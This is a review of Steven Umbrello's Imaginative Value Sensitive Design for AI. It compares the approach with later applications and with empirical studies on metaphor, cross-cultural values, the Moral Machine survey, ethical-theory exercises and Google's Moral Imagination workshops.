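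The point about unmet demands proves little, because a car that can save only one of two people will leave a demand unmet no matter how imaginatively its designers reasoned. The point about prototypical cases is stronger, because engineers cannot foresee every situation and write a response to each.

Engineers now rely less on written responses. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve train neural networks on large amounts of recorded driving. Umbrello's paper does not discuss such systems, and his objection seems to fit them less well, but the moral choice remains. A network trained on traffic moving at 110 would probably drive at 110 too unless the company restricted it, even though nobody had written a rule to make it speed.

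*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes a similar problem in an imaginary tax office, where software learns which tax returns to check for fraud. The designers can stop it from using ethnicity and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The software may still act as if it followed a biased rule that nobody programmed and that is hard to detect. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to monitor an AI system throughout its life and redesign it when necessary. The seven steps cover only the conceptual investigation, so a team would need to add this monitoring and redesign.

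### Superintelligence and alignment

Umbrello separates present AI from two hypothetical kinds: artificial general intelligence, which would match people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. He says that these future systems would be moral agents and raise questions about personhood and rights, while present systems are not moral agents. He cites other writers for this view and does not argue for it himself. The view supports his practical advice to pay more attention to designers and stakeholders and less to the moral agency of machines.

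He is more critical of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in line with human values. He says researchers in this field usually assume a dominant, human-centred Western morality without examining it. They then treat utilitarianism or deontology as the philosophical solution and turn to the technical problem of implementing it.

AI companies have since published statements of the values they want their models to have. Umbrello did not compare his claims with these statements, but they suggest he was only partly right. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more detailed rules, many about whose instructions a model should follow, but OpenAI does not derive them from utilitarianism or Kantian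 ethics. The charge of Western bias is harder to dismiss, since two American companies wrote these documents for models that people use worldwide.

### Later uses of the procedure

In 2021, Umbrello and various colleagues published three applications of VSD to AI. None of the applications uses the imaginative tools or cites *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, and all three start from named values.

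Umbrello and van de Poel write that "some value list could be desirable", so that designers do not overlook typical concerns about AI. They take values to promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and values to respect from a European Union expert group, which named human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Designers then add values from the particular context. Umbrello and van de Poel have a good reason for wanting a list as well as interviews, since stakeholders may fail to mention something important and designers may fail to consult a crucial group. But using a list is hard to reconcile with Umbrello's earlier advice to abandon core values, and one of the lists comes from a European body.

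Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, apply the same scheme to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that guides older people through exercises at home. They suggest emotional attachment as a value specific to this context. They also note that trust would extend beyond the bond between patient and carer to include the robot's suppliers, medical staff and regulators. This looks like a peripheral case of trust, which would make Johnson's theory a natural fit, but Umbrello and colleagues do not use it.

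The third application, Umbrello and Yampolskiy's *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (2021), also concerns autonomous vehicles. It proposes software that separates a car's "beliefs" about its surroundings, its "desires" (the goals it should reach) and its "intentions" (what it is currently doing to reach them). Engineers could then check why the car chose an action. Umbrello and Yampolskiy keep one idea from step 6, that transparency is a means and not an end, since revealing too much about a system can damage privacy.

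However, they concede that this rigid structure rules out built-in learning and adaptation. Umbrello had earlier complained about programming strict responses to prototypical cases, but he now recommended a car that works with a finite set of scenarios. The change makes sense if the aim is verification, because engineers can check a fixed set of responses more easily than a capacity to improvise.

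*Value Sensitive Design with Steven Umbrello* (Byford and Umbrello, 2021), a podcast interview from that July, still lists moral imagination among its topics. But the subject no longer seems central to Umbrello's work. *Steven Umbrello*, a profile from 4TU, an alliance of Dutch technical universities, includes the papers on care robots and AI for social good among his key publications, but not the one on imagination.

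It is unclear whether any design team has followed the seven steps. The University of Turin's repository shows 24 citations of *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* in Scopus, but researchers can cite the paper without using the procedure. For example, Marin (2025), in *Reflecting on values in technological innovation through science fiction narrative mapping*, cites Umbrello on the need to develop engineers' moral imagination but uses a different exercise. Marin thinks that developing moral imagination requires engineers to imagine how whole societies might react to a technology, in addition to imagining another individual's feelings as Johnson and Nussbaum recommend.

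Marin asked 19 master's students at Delft University of Technology to plot science fiction stories in small groups. Each group drew a card with an opening event, and later drew cards naming an emotion and a value to work into the story. The groups then planned a desirable, an undesirable and a plausible ending, which they were supposed to relate to the value. Most wrote a happy ending for the characters instead, and one group took "human well-being" to mean something like a trip to a spa. Marin concluded that the cards should include short definitions. Umbrello's fifth step, in which designers define a value starting from typical examples, might also have helped that group, though Marin did not try it.

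## Studies that test the argument and the method

Umbrello reports no experiment in *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*. He leaves others to find out which prototypes and metaphors people share across cultures. Researchers have studied parts of this question, some before Umbrello wrote, but none set out to test IVSD.

### Can a metaphor change people's minds?

If people reason through metaphors, as Johnson holds, changing the metaphor should sometimes change the conclusion. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested this with metaphors for crime. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus loose in a city. People wanted to hunt the beast and then kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop its spread, for example by teaching better hygiene.

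Next, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Each student then suggested what Addison should do. Two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and more jobs.

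Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online. The table gives the share of people in each group who favoured enforcement or, in the last two experiments, chose to look into the police or prisons instead of schools or the economy.

| Set-up | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several metaphors in the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
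| 3. No metaphor, but people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One metaphorical word, in the first sentence; people chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5. As in 4, but with the word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The metaphor made no reliable difference in the third and fifth experiments. So thinking about beasts was not enough, and the metaphor seemed to work only when it came early enough to affect how people read the rest of the report. Hardly anyone noticed its influence. In the first experiment, 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the crime figures.

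In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found a similar effect when people chose from a list of measures instead of thinking up their own. But neither study included a version of the report without the beast or virus metaphor, or asked people for their views before they read it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, filled both gaps by adding a version in which crime was simply "a problem" and, in two of their four experiments, asking for people's views beforehand. They also rewrote half of the reports to remove phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the first metaphor going. Participants ranked five measures against crime and scored one point for each of their top two that involved enforcement.

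In their main analyses, Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect. The average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Reading about crime had an effect whichever version people saw. In the first experiment, conducted in the Netherlands, the average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards.

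The task came from the 2013 study, so the result counts more directly against that study than against the experiments in which people wrote their own suggestions. A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that general opinion on crime had shifted but the metaphors still made a difference in two new experiments. If the effect is real, it seems to depend on the exact wording, the task and what people already think about crime.

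A fragile effect would not refute Johnson, because he is mostly concerned with metaphors that people have used all their lives, such as treating a favour as a debt. Reading the word "virus" in a newspaper report would not make people give those up. For the same reason, the crime experiments could not do much to confirm his theory. A closer test would change how people think about a favour and check whether they still believed they owed something in return.

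The experiments are more useful as a warning about interviews. Suppose a team asks families about a camera for an elderly parent's flat and calls it a "guardian" in half the interviews and a "warden" in the rest. If the two groups report different values, the team learns that its wording affects the answers. Umbrello's seventh step, in which designers check their tools for bias, could easily include such a comparison.

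### What do cultures share?

Umbrello wanted designers to stop assuming universal values and to assume shared ways of thinking instead. The closest study to the research he asked for is *What Defines the Good Person?*, published in 2007, before his paper. The psychologists Smith, Türk Smith and Christopher asked people in seven cultures to list the attributes of a good person, and compared the lists with experts' accounts of values and virtues. Concern for others was prominent across cultures, though the lists were not identical.

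This suggests that people's prototypes of a good person may overlap across cultures. But it doesn't show how people apply those prototypes to unfamiliar cases, which is what matters most to Umbrello. A team could learn that people everywhere expect a good person to be kind, and still not know whether it is kind to give a lonely man a robot built to act as if it loves him.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked directly for shared values. They searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft as a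 show of dominance.

The records did not mention every behaviour in every society, and they contain only what ethnographers chose to write down. The researchers also looked only for the values that their theory predicted. Even so, a result of 961 out of 962 is hard to reconcile with the idea that designers should give up looking for common values. It fits better with Friedman's earlier view that different customs can express the same underlying value.

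Umbrello could point out that one of the seven behaviours, returning favours, is also Johnson's schema of reciprocation. Perhaps people in every society approve of it because they think of a favour as a debt. The records can't settle this, since they show what people approved of but not how they reasoned. Researchers would have to study how people in each society talk about favours and what they infer from them.

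People who agree on values may also differ in how they resolve conflicts between them. In the Moral Machine survey, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in a crash it could not avoid. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

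The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men, so they were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. They also knew from the survey exactly who would die, information that no driver or car could have.

Together, the three studies suggest that people share some values at a general level but rank them differently. If so, a team designing for several countries has reason to keep a list of values and study how people in each country rank them. People could easily share ways of thinking too, but the evidence doesn't support Umbrello's proposal that designers replace shared values with shared ways of thinking.

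### Do ethical theories serve designers badly?

Umbrello objected that utilitarianism and Kantian ethics fail in unfamiliar cases. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) had 71 master's students in information systems apply ethical theories to new products. Twenty-four students analysed a smart teddy bear, 12 analysed an app for bicycle couriers, and 35, working mostly in pairs, analysed a telemedicine service that connects patients to doctors by video.

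After about six hours of teaching on the theories, the students answered three questions:

1. **Utilitarianism:** What consequences could widespread use of the product have for direct and indirect stakeholders?
2. **Virtue ethics:** How could it affect the character of those people?
3. **Deontology:** Which of your own principles, ones you would want as universal laws, would it support or harm?

The students came up with 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Utilitarianism produced 583 of these, virtue ethics 386 and deontology 295. Each theory led to between 74 and 79 different values, many of which suited the particular product. For the teddy bear, students thought about the relationship between child and parents, and wondered whether a constant digital companion would make a child less courageous.

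Bednar and Spiekermann compared the results with 11 themes that recur in published guidelines on AI ethics. For each product, the students had covered at least 10 of the 11 themes, along with many values not on the list. So the theories did not seem to stop the students from noticing what was new about a product, although Umbrello's argument might lead one to expect that they would.

But the students used the theories to generate ideas, not as rules to follow. They did not have to decide whether a courier's privacy should give way to a customer's wish to track a meal. Umbrello's complaint is mainly about decisions like that, so he could accept the whole result. He could add that the students identified 44 of the 47 virtues through virtue ethics, which does not rely on general laws.

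The study also had no group that worked without a theory. Such a group would surely have come up with some of the same ideas after thinking about a teddy bear for the same amount of time. All the students used the theories in the same order, so utilitarianism may have produced the most ideas partly because it came first. The order probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Bednar and Spiekermann found the same ranking in a pilot study that gave different theories to different people.

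A large set of ideas is not necessarily a good one, either. For each product, more than half of the participants mentioned privacy in the deontological analysis, and Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some were repeating what they had heard in public debate. About half of the value ideas concerned individuals, about a tenth were purely social, and very few concerned the natural environment. It is unclear whether this pattern reflects the theories or the students, and Bednar and Spiekermann suggest repeating the exercise in a more collectivist culture.

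A fair comparison with IVSD would need at least two more groups, one that used Umbrello's questions about prototypes and moral traditions and one that used no theory. Independent judges who didn't know which method each group had used could then assess the values the groups found.

### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Google has the most experience with moral imagination in design teams, but its workshops build mainly on the work of the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, whose idea of moral imagination differs from Johnson's. Werhane argues that people in organisations often do wrong because they have too narrow a picture of their situation, not simply because they break a rule. Engineers who think of a delivery app as a routing problem, for instance, may never consider how tired the couriers get. For Werhane, moral imagination is the ability to notice such a picture, question it and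 think of workable alternatives.

This is an ability that people can lack and learn, whereas Johnson's theory describes how everyone reasons. The two ideas are compatible, and the Google team also cites Johnson, but the workshops do not use Umbrello's seven steps, so they are only indirect evidence for IVSD. The workshops could show that engineers benefit from imagining other points of view even if Johnson were wrong about prototypes and metaphors.

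Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, described the method after more than 50 workshops. It had four steps:

1. **Reflection.** The team discusses the values behind its work and whether its current plans live up to them.
2. **Expansion.** Participants act out a story about their technology five or ten years in the future, arguing for opposing positions. They also consider the needs of different stakeholders and possible harms.
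3. **Evaluation.** Facilitators introduce several moral theories in outline. Participants use them to look at a conflict between values from different angles, and try to agree on a solution.
4. **Action.** The team writes "responsibility objectives", which can go into its ordinary planning documents.

The third step uses the theories that Umbrello wanted to move away from. Lange and colleagues thought engineers already tended to judge their work by its outcomes, and they wanted to add other considerations. Like Bednar and Spiekermann, they treated the theories as several ways to look at a problem, without asking anyone to adopt one.

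The 2023 paper argued for the method but did not test it. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 workshops, which about 1,000 people attended between 2019 and 2025. By this time they described the programme in three phases, called Reflect, Articulate and Action. They examined a selection of workshops in detail and checked the patterns they found against the rest. Their material included facilitators' notes, interviews with facilitators and some participants, and observations of ten workshops.

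Lange and colleagues studied why engineers sometimes stopped taking a workshop seriously and identified 24 "failure modes". Several would probably affect IVSD too. For example, early workshops relied too much on philosophical words such as "deontology", which put engineers off, so the facilitators switched to plainer terms. Umbrello's first step requires a team to identify "prototypical structures", and engineers might react to that term in the same way.

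Stories set too far in the future also caused trouble because participants could not recognise their own technology in them, but they would have learned little from a story set next month. Some senior engineers thought role-play was silly, and some junior ones felt uncomfortable doing it at work. One willing participant was often enough to get the others to join in.

Other problems came from the teams themselves. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and defended decisions that the team had already made. He also posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators began to collect written answers before each discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were challenging him. IVSD has no step to keep a senior member from dominating the discussion, and a team that discussed its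 prototypes aloud might record only the manager's.

Even willing participants sometimes passed responsibility to someone else, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in". Lange and colleagues found signs that teams kept discussing responsibility objectives after the workshop when these had reached the planning documents, while workshops that ended in a general conversation usually had little lasting effect.

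These observations are plausible, but they can't show that the workshops improved any product, because Lange and colleagues had no comparison group and no formal measures of outcomes. The teams had volunteered, so they were probably more open to ethics than most. The researchers all worked for Google during at least part of the project and were largely assessing their own programme. In 2023 they announced separate research on whether the method worked. Three years later they still had no formal evaluation, and they described their conclusions as "practitioner hypotheses" for others to test.

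### A class based on Johnson's theory

One small study is closer to Umbrello's proposal in its theory, though it concerns teaching, not design. Jalali, Matheis and Lohani (2022), in *Imagination and Moral Deliberation*, drew on Johnson to plan a single 150-minute ethics session for ten science and engineering undergraduates at Virginia Tech. The students watched the opening of the film *12 Angry Men* and looked for problems in the jurors' judgements. They also discussed a short story by Ursula Le Guin and a real dispute over water quality and fish consumption in Washington State.

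Afterwards, five students wrote that they had become more aware of how they reasoned about ethics. One noticed that their thinking changed with the situation, often in ways that justified what they already wanted to do. This is close to what Umbrello hoped designers would learn by examining their prejudgments. However, none of the students explicitly mentioned imagination or feelings when describing what they had learned about moral reasoning.

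The students also chose the five most important concepts in ethical decision-making from a list of 14. Eight of the ten students included consequences, more than chose any other concept. This is weak evidence of which theory they had absorbed, because a utilitarian would favor that answer and so might Johnson, who wants people to imagine where their actions will lead.

This study also had no comparison group, and Jalali and colleagues write that their data are too limited for a firm conclusion about the session's influence. In a group interview, the students said they had liked the session but wanted less philosophy and more concrete examples.
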